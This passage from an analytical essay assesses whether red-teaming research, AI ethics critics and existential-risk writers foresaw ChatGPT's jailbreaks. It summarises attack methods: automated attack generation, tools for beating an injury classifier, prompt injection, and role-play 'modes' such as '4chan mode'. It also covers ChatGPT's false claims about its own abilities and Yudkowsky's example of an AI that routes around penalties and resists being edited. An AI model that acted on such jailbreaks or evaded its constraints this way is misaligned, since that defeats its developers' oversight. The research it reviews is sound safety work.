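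One defence that Xu and colleagues tried resembled later refusal training. They ran a filter over the chatbot's training conversations. Wherever it flagged the latest message or the reply that the chatbot was supposed to learn, they replaced the reply with an abrupt change of subject, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding. The chatbot then learned to change the subject without a filter running alongside it.

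On ordinary conversations from Reddit, this cut the share of replies flagged by an automatic check from 10.0% to 0.9%, partly because the chatbot changed the subject in 66.1% of the conversations. Xu and colleagues then tested several versions on 180 conversations in which workers had tried to provoke a chatbot, and asked people to judge the replies.

| Version of the chatbot | Replies judged acceptable |
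|---|---|
| No safety measures | 55.0% |
| Trained to change the subject | 75.6% to 78.3% |
| Separate filter | 87.2% |
| Separate filter, also trained on workers' attacks | 94.4% |
| The same, plus a filter for sensitive topics | 96.6% |

The training removed about nine-tenths of the flagged replies in ordinary conversation but only about half of the bad replies under attack, so testing only ordinary conversations would have made the problem look nearly solved. The comparison is rough because a program judged one set of replies and people judged the other.

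The separate filter did much better, and Xu and colleagues recommended it. However, they tested it on 180 recorded conversations in which workers had attacked a range of chatbots without trying to beat this particular filter. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on image detectors had already shown that a defense can do well on such a test and still fail against attacks designed to beat it.

Xu and colleagues also found that blocking a list of forbidden words barely helped, because the chatbot could be offensive using only permitted ones. They trained some smaller chatbots whose conversational style only the developers could set, using a special marker. With the style set to "hostile", only 21.1% of replies to the attacks were acceptable, compared with 62.2% with no style set. Setting it to "calm" gave no improvement. ChatGPT's users could ask for a character themselves in plain English, so this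 result looks like a distant precursor of the role-play jailbreak, though Xu and colleagues did not draw that conclusion.

### Attacks written by a language model

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind and New York University used a language model to write the attacks in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). They targeted a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. DeepMind had not trained this chatbot to refuse anything, relying instead on a hand-written prompt, inserted before each conversation, to steer it towards good behaviour.

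Perez and colleagues generated the attacks by having another copy of Gopher continue a numbered list of questions to ask someone, until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot answered each one, and a classifier that the team had trained on Xu and colleagues' conversations flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

The team then trained the question-writing model to do better, using reinforcement learning. If $x$ is a question, $y$ is the chatbot's answer and $r(x,y)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is offensive, the training aimed to increase

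$$E\left[r(x,y)\right]$$

with a penalty for drifting too far from the model's earlier way of writing. This resembles the last step of RLHF, except that the reward goes to whatever makes another model misbehave. With the weakest penalty the team tried, over 40% of questions drew an offensive answer. But variety had suffered. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of the questions, because asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it was so reliable.

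These questions were fluent and plausible for a person to ask, unlike the gibberish triggers of 2019. Only 2.3% of the first batch were themselves flagged as offensive, compared with 36% of the opening questions that human attackers had written for Xu and colleagues. A filter that checked only the user's messages would probably have missed many of these questions.

This is good evidence that attacks in plain language can be automated, but it comes from a chatbot with no refusals to overcome. Perez and colleagues presented the method as a way for developers to find failures before users did, but warned that it would not find them all. One remedy they suggested was close to refusal training. It involved giving the chatbot more examples of speakers who reject a question's premise or decline to answer.

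### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, set itself a more demanding goal in a project proposed by Paul Christiano. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) were interested in future systems for which a single failure could be catastrophic. They practised on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe, a story in which somebody gets hurt.

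In their system, a language model trained on fan fiction read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A separate classifier estimated how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury, and blocked it if the estimate was above a very low threshold. The classifier therefore also rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but readers thought the surviving sentences were almost as good as unfiltered ones.

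Contractors attacked the classifier by writing passages that described an injury it failed to detect. They worked unaided in the first round. For the second, the researchers used GPT-3 to paraphrase successful attacks. In the third, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers retrained the classifier on the results of each round.

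Contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure in the final classifier, up from 13 minutes for the original. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The ordinary failure rate did not change. In a test on about 100,000 passages, 2,447 of which contained an injury, the original and final classifiers each missed two.

The remaining failures were also somewhat subtler. One of the worst passages that got past the original classifier mentioned that a character's injured hand was his only one. In a comparable example for the final classifier, a dead girl sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too. Contractors found these examples, but members of Redwood's own team, using different tactics, could still get passages with direct injuries past the classifiers. Attacks that beat the final classifier also worked nearly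 as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that most of the weaknesses had been there from the start and that three rounds of training had not fixed them.

Scott Alexander cited this project in December 2022 to explain what had happened to ChatGPT. He wrote that Redwood had used RLHF, OpenAI's main strategy, and had needed to punish 6,000 wrong responses to halve the rate of wrong responses per unit of time. He was wrong that Redwood had used RLHF. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled examples, but never trained the story-writing model to avoid injuries. The model kept generating them, and the classifier filtered them out. The project is therefore better evidence about filters than about refusal training.

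His figure of 6,000 is better supported. The three rounds added 18,910 passages to the training data, of which people had labelled roughly 6,350 as containing an injury. Contractors also wrote or rewrote 6,396 passages by hand, so it isn't clear which number he meant. The rate at which attackers found failures did halve. But Alexander later wrote only that Redwood had halved its AI's "failure rate", which a reader could easily take to mean the rate in ordinary use. That rate stayed at two in 2,447. He also guessed that another 6,000 examples might halve the rate again, which Redwood had not tested.

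### Instructions and rules in September 2022

In September 2022, Riley Goodside, a data scientist, showed publicly that programs built on GPT-3 would often ignore their developer's instructions if the text they were processing contained an instruction to do so. Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection", after an older attack in which someone slips database commands into a form. Prompt injection took only a sentence of English. But it overrode a developer's written instruction, which sits in the same stream of text as the user's words, whereas refusals come from training that has changed the model itself. Prompt injection therefore supports the claim that plain language would be enough for an attack, but is weaker evidence about whether training removes a capability.

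The same month, DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) described Sparrow, a chatbot given a list of explicit rules. Attackers saw one rule at a time, such as a ban on making unsupported assumptions about the user, and tried to steer the chatbot into breaking it. This is a more precise test than asking people to provoke bad behaviour in general. But the instructions asked for a "reasonable conversation" on a topic where the rule might break, so someone who followed them closely would have been unlikely to invent the DAN jailbreak.

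### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

The exercise most relevant to ChatGPT took place at the AI company Anthropic. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowdworkers in the United States. As far as they knew, theirs was the only public collection that included attacks on a model trained with RLHF to be safe.

Workers chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". After each message they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure at every turn. Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At the end, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4. They did not know which of four kinds of model they were talking to:

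- a plain language model, which had seen one sample conversation to show it the format;
- a prompted model, which had seen 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant;
- a model with rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and offered only the two that another model scored as least harmful;
- an RLHF model, trained to write replies that would score well in the first place.

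Each kind came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

The scores came from a preference model, which works like the reward model in InstructGPT. Ganguli and colleagues trained it on the workers' choices between pairs of replies, so that it gave lower scores to more harmful ones. They judged a conversation by its worst moment. If $h(y_i \mid c_i)$ is the score for the assistant's reply $y_i$, given everything in the conversation before it, $c_i$, then the harmlessness score for the whole conversation is

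$$\min_i\, h(y_i \mid c_i)$$

By this measure, RLHF models got steadily harder to attack as they grew, while the other three kinds showed no such trend. The 14 sample conversations made little difference, which surprised Ganguli and colleagues because the same method had reduced toxic output in their earlier tests. They suspected those tests had been less adversarial than attacks by a person who keeps trying. The rejection sampling models were the hardest to attack overall, apparently because they tended to be evasive, although the largest RLHF model matched them on the harmlessness score.

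There are two reasons to discount this result, although it was the most encouraging in the field at the time. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably have expected larger models with more RLHF to resist attacks increasingly well.

Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that they judged the RLHF models by the same kind of score the models had been trained to maximise. A larger model that scored better might be safer, or it might just be better at earning the score. The workers' own ratings, which don't have this problem, showed no clear trend with size. But those ratings are noisy, and the noise may have hidden a real improvement. When three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original workers was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

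The other reason is that the result depends on who was attacking. About 50 workers produced 80% of the attacks. Anthropic paid workers for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some reused a template, asking for an insult about one group after another. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned some Python. The largest prompted model received nearly half of the attacks because the team needed training data from it. The three RLHF models together received 7,871.

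### "4chan mode"

Anthropic's staff had also attacked the models informally, and they found a class of attacks that the crowdworkers had not. Ganguli and colleagues describe these "roleplay attacks" on the RLHF model when discussing the limits of their data. The attacks exploit the model's helpfulness by asking it to play a malevolent character. When staff asked it to enter "4chan mode", named after an internet forum notorious for offensive posts, it produced the kind of material found there.

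This is the closest published forerunner of the ChatGPT jailbreaks. The chatbot was trained with RLHF to be harmless, and the attack takes one plain request. The attack resembles the invented "modes" that ChatGPT's users announced on release day. By the standards set for the five claims, the passage rates *stated* for the claim that plain language will be enough. It also *implies* that training hides a capability without removing it, since the model could still write the material that its training had discouraged. But the passage gives no numbers and leaves open how often the attack worked, on what subjects, and whether it could extract dangerous information as well as insults.

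The role-play finding complicates the trend with model size. RLHF had rewarded models for doing what people ask and for avoiding harm. These goals conflict when someone asks directly for something harmful, and training can teach the model to refuse. Role-play disguises the conflict, because a helpful assistant normally agrees to play a character. A larger model might be better at recognising harmful requests, so direct requests would fail more often, but it might also be better at staying in character, so role-play would work better. Ganguli and colleagues measured the combined effect only for the attacks in their data, which didn't include role-play.

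So the average score could improve at every model size while the easiest attack still worked. The paragraph about role-play was more useful than the trend for forecasting what would happen to ChatGPT, because an attacker needs only one working method. But it would have been easy to miss, because it takes up a few lines near the end of a long paper whose abstract reports that RLHF models become harder to attack.

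It is also unclear which group should get the credit, because Anthropic's researchers were building the systems they attacked and don't clearly belong with the ethics critics, the existential-risk researchers or the robustness researchers.

### Did OpenAI know?

Yudkowsky later explained that he had inferred OpenAI's surprise at the first day's jailbreaks partly from what ChatGPT told users about itself. ChatGPT often said it lacked an ability, then showed that ability when given a slightly different request. Yudkowsky doubted that the people who trained these answers had meant to make ChatGPT lie. He thought they more likely believed the answers were mostly true, because they thought their training had worked.

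One reply to this argument was that ChatGPT made all kinds of false statements about itself. It had told one user that it could not give false answers, which nobody at OpenAI could have believed. The company had probably written a few sample replies correctly saying that the model couldn't do something, such as browse the internet, and the model had copied the format whether or not the statement was true. Raters might then have preferred a long, slightly inaccurate refusal to a dull, correct one. This explanation seems sufficient, so ChatGPT's statements about itself give little support to Yudkowsky's inference.

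Another reply, apparently by Christiano, disputed the whole inference. He had a "fairly strong guess" that OpenAI's staff already knew how to get around the refusals, and pointed to the company's launch warning that ChatGPT would sometimes respond to harmful instructions. He considered three other explanations for the warning: OpenAI had never seen ChatGPT follow a harmful instruction and was only hedging, it thought ChatGPT did so at random about 1% of the time, or it had found ways around the refusals and assumed that Twitter users would not. He found none of these plausible. He accepted that Twitter had probably found funnier attacks than OpenAI had, and perhaps more reliable ones.

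He also thought releasing ChatGPT with weak refusals made sense. The information it gave away was easy to find with a search engine. If OpenAI mainly feared embarrassment, it was largely protected as long as users had to make a deliberate effort to get a bad answer. And a public failure would encourage other researchers to try to do better.

Both sides also cited Anthropic's experiment. One commenter had looked through the released attacks and found even the most "successful" ones on the best RLHF model rather dull, and much less damaging than what users had done to ChatGPT. To him this suggested that a careful company could test a model in good faith with hundreds of people and still badly underestimate what the internet would do to it. The response was that Anthropic's staff had found role-play attacks without the internet's help. On this view, developers could discover the attacks but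 lacked a model that could resist them.

Anthropic's paper shows that a developer could find the main type of attack in advance. The paper was public by September 2022, so OpenAI's staff could have read about the attack even if they had not found it themselves. It would be surprising if none of them knew about it. OpenAI did not describe any attacks before the launch, but this is weak evidence that its staff were unaware of them. Ganguli and colleagues observed that companies that red team their models have strong incentives to keep the results private.

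But someone who knows that role-play sometimes works may still expect it to work rarely, on only a few subjects, or only for very patient people. Neither Yudkowsky nor his critics cited any record of how often OpenAI expected its refusals to fail. The company probably wasn't surprised that users got through, but it may have been surprised by how many ways they found in a day.

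## What did AI ethics critics predict?

In March 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT, Microsoft released a chatbot on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. AI ethics critics studied that failure, and over the next five years published some of the best-known warnings about language models. They expected hostile users and harmful text, but wrote much less about users getting past a model's safeguards, partly because they were concerned instead with whom the safeguards would silence.

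### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and wanted it to learn how people talk from its conversations with them. Peter Lee, speaking for the company afterwards, said that his colleagues had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay also had prepared replies for some sensitive topics, such as the 2014 death of Eric Garner after police put him in a chokehold. Within 24 hours of its launch, Tay was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages.

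Lee blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability he did not describe. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* reports that many people believed the attackers had simply asked Tay to repeat phrases after them, which it both repeated and learned. Lee accepted full responsibility "for not seeing this possibility ahead of time".

In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, the computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue that Microsoft should have foreseen the vulnerability that users exploited in its Tay chatbot. They define learning software as software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. They argue that such software always has this sort of vulnerability, so its developers should expect it. In their view, a developer who doesn't know how a program will behave has no excuse for releasing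 it.

The paper's title could be criticized as hindsight, since the paper came out more than a year after Tay. In response, the paper quotes its authors' earlier work. In 2008 they wrote that anyone who deploys an artificial agent, such as a bot on the internet, shares responsibility for the harm it does, and in 2011 that they preferred such agents to be "boringly predictable". These passages warn about unpredictable software in general and don't mention people setting out to corrupt it, so they are rather weak as predictions of Tay. The 2017 paper is early enough to count as a prediction for ChatGPT, and by then its authors had a real attack to reason from.

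It is unclear how much of their reasoning applies to ChatGPT. Tay kept learning after its release, so an attacker could change how it spoke to everyone else. A ChatGPT user who announced an invented "mode" changed only his own conversation, and other people had to paste in the same prompt to get the same result. If the common account of the attack is right, Tay's users also supplied much of the offensive material, whereas ChatGPT produced things its users had not typed, such as instructions for hot-wiring a car. The safeguards that Lee and New America describe were filters and prepared replies, not training to refuse. Tay is good evidence that users will attack a chatbot on purpose, but it is not evidence about whether training removes a capability or only hides it.

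Miller and colleagues contrast learning software with ordinary programs, whose code stops changing at release and whose developers can usually trace an error to its cause. ChatGPT falls between the two, because OpenAI's updates changed it from time to time but conversations alone did not. The argument about learning from hostile users therefore mostly doesn't apply to ChatGPT, but the argument about tracing errors applies much better. Miller and colleagues call neural networks "notoriously opaque" and doubt that anyone has the expertise to correct their behaviour instantly, which fairly describes OpenAI's position during the weeks it was patching against DAN.

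They also objected to how Microsoft had tested Tay. Lee had defended public trials by arguing that AI developers need to iterate with many people. Miller and colleagues replied that an experiment on people needs volunteers, a controlled setting and something like a university's ethics review board. They thought Microsoft's staff should at least have monitored Tay closely during its first day, so that attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. Someone could have made the same complaint about ChatGPT's launch, although staff can't practically check each reply when a chatbot answers a huge number of users privately and at once.

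Like ethics critics, the Future of Life Institute, known for its work on existential risk, drew a lesson about hostile users. Its *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), published four days after Tay's launch, observed that Microsoft had apparently not anticipated deliberate trolling.

### "Stochastic Parrots"

The critics' most famous paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), is about language models in general. In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a language model stitches together word sequences from its training data based on how words combine, without reference to what they mean. When they presented the paper in March 2021, the largest models were base models such as GPT-3. They spend much of it on the energy such models use, the prejudices in internet text, and the research effort they think the field is wasting on ever larger models.

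Bender and colleagues warn of bad actors who want large amounts of fluent text and do not care whether it is true. Their main example is McGuffie and Newhouse's finding that GPT-3 could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist. Extremists could fill recruitment forums with such text to make newcomers feel surrounded by like-minded people. This persona, produced on request, looks a lot like DAN. But nobody had trained GPT-3 to refuse to write propaganda, so the persona only had to set the style, not get around a refusal.

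Bender and colleagues also cite a method for extracting personal details that a model has memorised from its training data, and note that larger models are more susceptible to it than smaller ones. This method does involve a motivated user attacking a language model by prompting it. The finding came from security research led by Nicholas Carlini, so the critics deserve credit for recognising its importance rather than for discovering it.

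They also imagined users asking for "dangerous knowledge", such as advice on avoiding tax. The user would know that the answer was synthetic and therefore not credible, but could still use it for clues about the training data and then search the web more effectively. This view understates the risk if a model's answers are often right, but sceptics thought something similar about the recipes in ChatGPT's release-day screenshots.

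Bender and colleagues use "filtering" to mean filtering the training data. One large dataset excluded every web page containing any of about 400 words that its makers considered obscene or otherwise bad, most of them related to sex. They objected that this would also remove pages written by and for LGBTQ people, and that a word list would miss much abuse because abuse often contains no taboo words. They recommended choosing carefully what goes into a dataset and collecting no more than the developers can document.

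"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" does not discuss users getting around a model's safety training. This omission is understandable, since the paper came out a year before InstructGPT. Ways of steering a model's output already existed, though. Bender and colleagues mention them in a footnote, but only to deny that a steered model has intentions, and they do not ask whether a user could undo the steering.

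A defender of the paper could argue that its central claim implies jailbreaks. If a model handles only the form of language, refusal training teaches it to react to certain forms, and a user who rewords a refused request should get an answer. Bender and colleagues offer some support for this when they note that models stop doing well on tests of understanding once researchers remove misleading cues from the questions.

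That argument takes more than one short inference, and it only partly fits what happened in December 2022. ChatGPT's refusals did depend too much on the form of a request. But the rewordings worked because ChatGPT could follow an elaborate set-up, stay in character and put forbidden content into verse, and Bender and colleagues tended to play down such abilities. Someone who took the parrot image literally might well have expected ChatGPT to lose track of the set-up.

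Bender and colleagues come closest to the question of jailbreaks in a footnote about "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to find the causes. They suggest pre-mortems as one way to build a culture that examines a model's worst performance as well as its average and best. Robustness researchers had been urging the makers of image classifiers to do much the same.

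### Toxic text from retrained models

The experiment in *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) bears most directly on whether training removes a capability. The researchers took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half, and had language models continue from the first half. They scored the results with Perspective API, a widely used classifier for toxicity, which is roughly the chance that a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. More than 77,000 of the half-sentences were not toxic. The researchers generated 25 continuations for each one and counted how often at least one was toxic.

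The figure for the harmless half-sentences was 48% for GPT-2 and 50% for GPT-3, which is more than a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 tested.

They then tried to make GPT-2's output less toxic. One method blocked a list of bad words. A second trained the model further on documents labelled toxic or non-toxic, then put the non-toxic label in front of each prompt. A third trained it further on only non-toxic text, from a collection of around 150,000 documents. Another, PPLM, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses a classifier to push its internal state away from toxicity as it writes.

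| GPT-2 with | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| no changes | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| blocked words | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| non-toxic label | 26% | 44% | 84% |
| further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| PPLM | 5% | 17% | 49% |

PPLM looks best, but it was so slow that Gehman and colleagues drew only ten continuations per prompt from it, which gave it fewer chances to fail. With 25 continuations, its 17% failure rate could have been as high as about 37%.

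Further training on non-toxic text is the nearest of these methods to refusal training, because it changes the model itself. It seems to have worked much better without a prompt, where the failure rate fell by nearly three-quarters, than on toxic prompts, where it fell by a third. Most of that gap comes from the way the researchers counted. If every continuation had the same independent chance $p$ of being toxic, and $P$ is the chance of at least one toxic result in 25, then

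$$p = 1-(1-P)^{1/25}$$

On this rough assumption, the training cut the chance that a continuation would be toxic by about 76% with no prompt, 60% with non-toxic prompts and 57% with toxic ones. It didn't eliminate toxic text in any setting, and either kind of prompt partly undid its effect.

Gehman and colleagues found that a retrained language model usually wrote inoffensively but could still produce toxic text, even in response to an ordinary sentence. This is the best evidence in the ethics literature for the claim that training hides a capability without removing it. They asked whether a model can ever fully "forget" the toxic text it first learned from, and suggested that models might be memorising such text, or that toxic examples might stand out more and so be harder to unlearn.

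This evidence has limits. The classifier makes mistakes, and small error rates add up over 25 tries. If it wrongly flagged one harmless continuation in a hundred, it would flag at least one in 25 about 22% of the time, which would account for nearly all of the 23% in the table. Such errors can't explain the 59% on toxic prompts, though, and they can't easily explain the 327 half-sentences that led every model in the study, including the cleaned-up ones, to produce at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. A more basic limit is that the further training only showed the model more of other kinds of text and never marked a toxic sentence as wrong. Refusal training, which penalises bad answers directly, might have removed more of the toxicity.

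Gehman and colleagues could not test whether plain language is enough to break a safeguard, because GPT-2 had no refusals for a user to overcome. Their prompts were in plain English and the treated models failed, but the prompts were half-sentences taken from web pages, not written to get past a safeguard. Toxic text followed in some of the 25 runs without anyone asking for it. They measured something closer to the rate of failure in ordinary use.

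Many of the 327 half-sentences were toxic themselves, but some of the innocent-looking ones contained an opening quotation mark. To a text predictor, that mark is a sign that the next words will be someone else's speech, which may be much ruder than the text before it. Later role-play jailbreaks seem to exploit something similar, though Gehman and colleagues did not pursue the point.

### Critics inside the companies

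Two long surveys of the risks from language systems appeared in 2021, though it is debatable whether they count as ethics criticism. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) sorts 21 risks into six areas, from discrimination to environmental harm. All 23 authors list DeepMind as an affiliation. They include Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, and Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety. Irving and Weidinger both later worked on Sparrow, DeepMind's rule-following chatbot.

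One of the survey's six areas is malicious use, which covers people who deliberately use a model for disinformation, fraud, surveillance or harmful code. Under information hazards, the survey mentions true answers that could help someone cover up a crime. Several of the things people asked ChatGPT for on its first day would fit under one of these headings, but a list of what people might do with a model's answers isn't a prediction about its refusals.

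In their section on toxic language, Weidinger and colleagues discuss the harm refusals can cause even when they work as intended. A chatbot trained to avoid subjects associated with hate speech might fail to answer questions about the Holocaust but answer questions about the Cultural Revolution, and so contribute to the erasure of shared knowledge. They also cite evidence that toxicity detectors wrongly flag African American English more often than other text, and that methods for reducing toxic output work less well for marginalised groups. Bender and colleagues had made the same kind of objection to the list of 400 words.

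This concern was reasonable, and it helps explain why the critics overlooked attackers who would try to get around a safeguard. They were thinking of people with innocent purposes whom the safeguard had wrongly blocked. Both problems arise when refusals depend too much on the surface features of a request, and a developer who loosens refusals to help innocent users may make an attacker's job easier.

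Emily Dinan, who had run Facebook's 2019 contest between crowdworkers and a filter, wrote the other survey, *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, with colleagues in industry and at universities. It describes three ways a chatbot can fail. The chatbot can produce harmful content itself, a failure the survey names after Tay. It can also go along with something harmful that a user has said, or give bad advice in a situation where that is dangerous, such as a medical emergency. The survey came with tests for developers to run before a release. Some of these used messages that crowdworkers had written to provoke earlier chatbots, so Dinan and her colleagues clearly expected deliberate attacks in everyday English.

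Both groups of authors are ethics critics by subject. They wrote mainly about present harms, and Weidinger and colleagues explicitly leave out superintelligence and anything that depends on capabilities several years away. They are not critics by position, because many of them worked for the companies, and a large part of the critics' case is that companies escape accountability. Whether they count as critics matters for the grades because the insiders had watched people try to break a chatbot, which most outside critics had not.

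### After the jailbreaks

Birhane and Deborah Raji wrote "ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap" for Wired. (Galactica was a model for scientific writing that Meta had taken offline in November after about three days of criticism.) The Mozilla Foundation's *Deb Raji*, a page that lists her work, dates the essay to 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release and so too late to count as a prediction. The page summarises it as being about the need for accountability when companies deploy large language models. That theme continues the argument Miller and colleagues had made about Tay, that a company which releases a system it can't predict is answerable for the result.

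In December 2023, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, argued that aligning a model, with RLHF for example, protects against accidental harms but not intentional ones. Most people who ask a chatbot for help don't want abuse or dangerous advice, and training has succeeded in making it much rarer for them to get any. But someone determined to do harm can look for a jailbreak, retrain a freely available model to drop its refusals, or use a model that never had any.

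The following March they went further and argued that safety is not a property of a model. Suppose someone asks for a persuasive email from a company to its customers. A marketer and a fraudster can make this request in identical words, so a model can't refuse the fraudster without also refusing the marketer. More training can't solve this, because the prompt doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart. The defence has to be somewhere else, such as in email filters.

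The argument is strongest for requests like that one, where the harm depends on who is asking. It is weaker where the answer would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, because a refusal that held would do some good whatever the asker's purpose. It also leaves out most of the people who jailbroke ChatGPT on its first day. They got bad answers on purpose, so the harm was not accidental, but many did it for fun and had no use for the answers.

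Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety depends on more than the model, which rules out refusals that hold against people determined to get around them. This would have been a real prediction if they had published it before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Earlier critics had published parts of the argument. Bender and colleagues wrote in 2021 that any measure of whether a model's output is appropriate has to relate to a particular social context, and they put the word "safety" in quotation marks when they discussed verifying it. Weidinger and colleagues observed that the same factual statement can be sex education in one setting and profanity in another, and listed limits on access and permitted uses among the possible remedies. These passages anticipate the idea that safety depends on more than the model, but they address whose standards should decide what is acceptable, while Narayanan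 and Kapoor were concerned with users who hide what they want.

The critics wrote less about the half of the argument that concerns intention. Bender and colleagues distinguish harms that arise without malice from those caused by bad actors, but don't suggest that training would deal with the first and fail against the second. The experiment by Xu and colleagues had already provided some evidence for this, since their training worked much less well under attack than in ordinary conversation. In the texts discussed here, no critic used that difference to predict how the next generation of chatbots would behave.

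### Grades for the ethics critics

The grades depend on who counts as an AI ethics critic. The table starts with the outside critics of Tay and of large models, then adds the toxicity experiment by language researchers at a university and a research institute, and finally the two surveys from 2021.

| Claim | Miller and Bender, with their colleagues | Adding Gehman and colleagues | Adding the 2021 surveys |
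|---|---|---|---|
| Training hides a capability | Absent | Implied | Implied |
| Users will attack on purpose | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Plain language will be enough | Absent | Absent | Implied |
| Attacks can be automated and will transfer | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The problem will last for years | Implied | Implied | Implied |

The critics did best at predicting deliberate attacks, wherever the boundary is drawn. Miller and colleagues told developers to expect attacks like the one on Tay, and Bender and colleagues described users extracting memorised data from a model that no longer learns. General warnings about misuse are much more common in this literature, but they do not raise the grade.

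The critics' grade on hidden capabilities is based entirely on work by Gehman and colleagues. It is no higher than *implied* because they raised forgetting as an open question and tested a milder kind of training than RLHF.

The Dinan survey is the only one of these texts that changes the grade on plain language, because it treated provocation in everyday English as something to test for. Reading it as a prediction of plain-language jailbreaks is still an inference, since its tests measured how chatbots respond to provocation, not whether a user could talk one out of a trained refusal. Anthropic's researchers described role-play as a way past a safeguard in 2022, but none of these texts does.

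None of this work automated the search for attacks or tested whether an attack found on one model would work on another. The 327 half-sentences do show that different models share weaknesses, but Gehman and colleagues found them by running the same prompts through every model. They cite Wallace and colleagues, who searched for gibberish triggers on one model and then tried them on others, as a separate line of research.

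The critics only weakly implied that patches and larger models would not end the problem for years. Miller and colleagues doubted that anyone could quickly correct a neural network, and Bender and colleagues noted that memorised data gets easier to extract as models grow. GPT-3 scored no better on toxicity than a far smaller model, which also suggests that size alone would not help, although neither model had been trained to avoid toxic text. The critics did not predict when a fix would arrive. Most argued that companies should collect better data, build smaller models or hold back a release, so they had little reason to forecast how well refusals would work in systems they thought nobody should be deploying yet.

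## What did existential-risk researchers predict?

Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI had been writing about how safeguards could fail for years before ChatGPT. In most of their scenarios, the AI looks for a way around the safeguard, and people typing clever requests rarely appear. Their best claim to have foreseen jailbreaks rests on Eliezer Yudkowsky's thought experiment about an AI that wants to give people heroin. The strength of that claim depends on whether it matters if the AI or a user is looking for the way around the safeguard.

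### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, the website he helped start in the mid-2010s to explain technical ideas. The argument concerns an AI that scores every option it can find and takes the one with the highest score. If the programmers dislike that option and add a penalty that rules it out, the AI takes the best option left, which may be the one most similar to the option they banned. By December 2022, the argument was familiar enough for Yudkowsky to greet it as "Good old Nearest Unblocked Neighbor".

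In the article's example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. Encouraged, the programmers make it more powerful, and it begins planning to give people heroin. They catch this in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. The AI then gets slightly smarter and plans to give people cocaine instead. When they penalise the known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. Once they penalise every psychoactive drug, it plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. The programmers block each of these plans, and the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. By the time it thinks of altering people's brains directly, it is capable enough to stop anyone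 from editing it.

In symbols, with $S_i$ for the options the AI can think of at stage $i$, $U_i$ for the score it gives them and $P_i$ for the new penalty, the story repeats two steps:

$$X_i = \underset{x \in S_i}{\arg\max}\; U_i(x), \qquad U_{i+1}(x) = U_i(x) - P_i(x)$$

Suppose, with invented scores, that taking out the garbage scores 10 and giving people heroin scores 90. The penalty of 100 reduces heroin to −10, so the AI goes back to taking out the garbage and the problem looks solved. When the AI later becomes able to think of cocaine, $S_i$ gains an option that scores 89 and carries no penalty. Cocaine scores well for the same reason heroin did, and the penalty covers only what the programmers had thought of, so the AI would choose cocaine even without a hidden preference for drugs or any hostility to the penalty.

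Yudkowsky attached three conditions to this prediction. The AI must be conducting some kind of search, so that blocking one answer leads it to a similar one. The set of options must be too complicated for anyone to list every option similar to a banned one. The programmers must be unable to define exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because it has only nine squares, and no other square is nearly equivalent to the centre. Chess fails the third because a program can recognise a won game exactly, however complicated the play.

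On Arbital, Yudkowsky considered showing an AI human-labelled examples of what to avoid and letting it work out the rest. He thought the examples were unlikely to cover everything that people would object to, because concepts that seem simple to people can be very hard to specify. "Poisonous" is one word to a person, but the boundary between poisonous and harmless substances is extremely complicated in terms of molecular biology. People also find "do this, but not in some weird, bad way" a simple instruction, largely because they interpret it using their own values. He expected the problem to come back each time someone added a patch and the AI's options then expanded. This is the passage closest to refusal training, in which contractors supply such examples.

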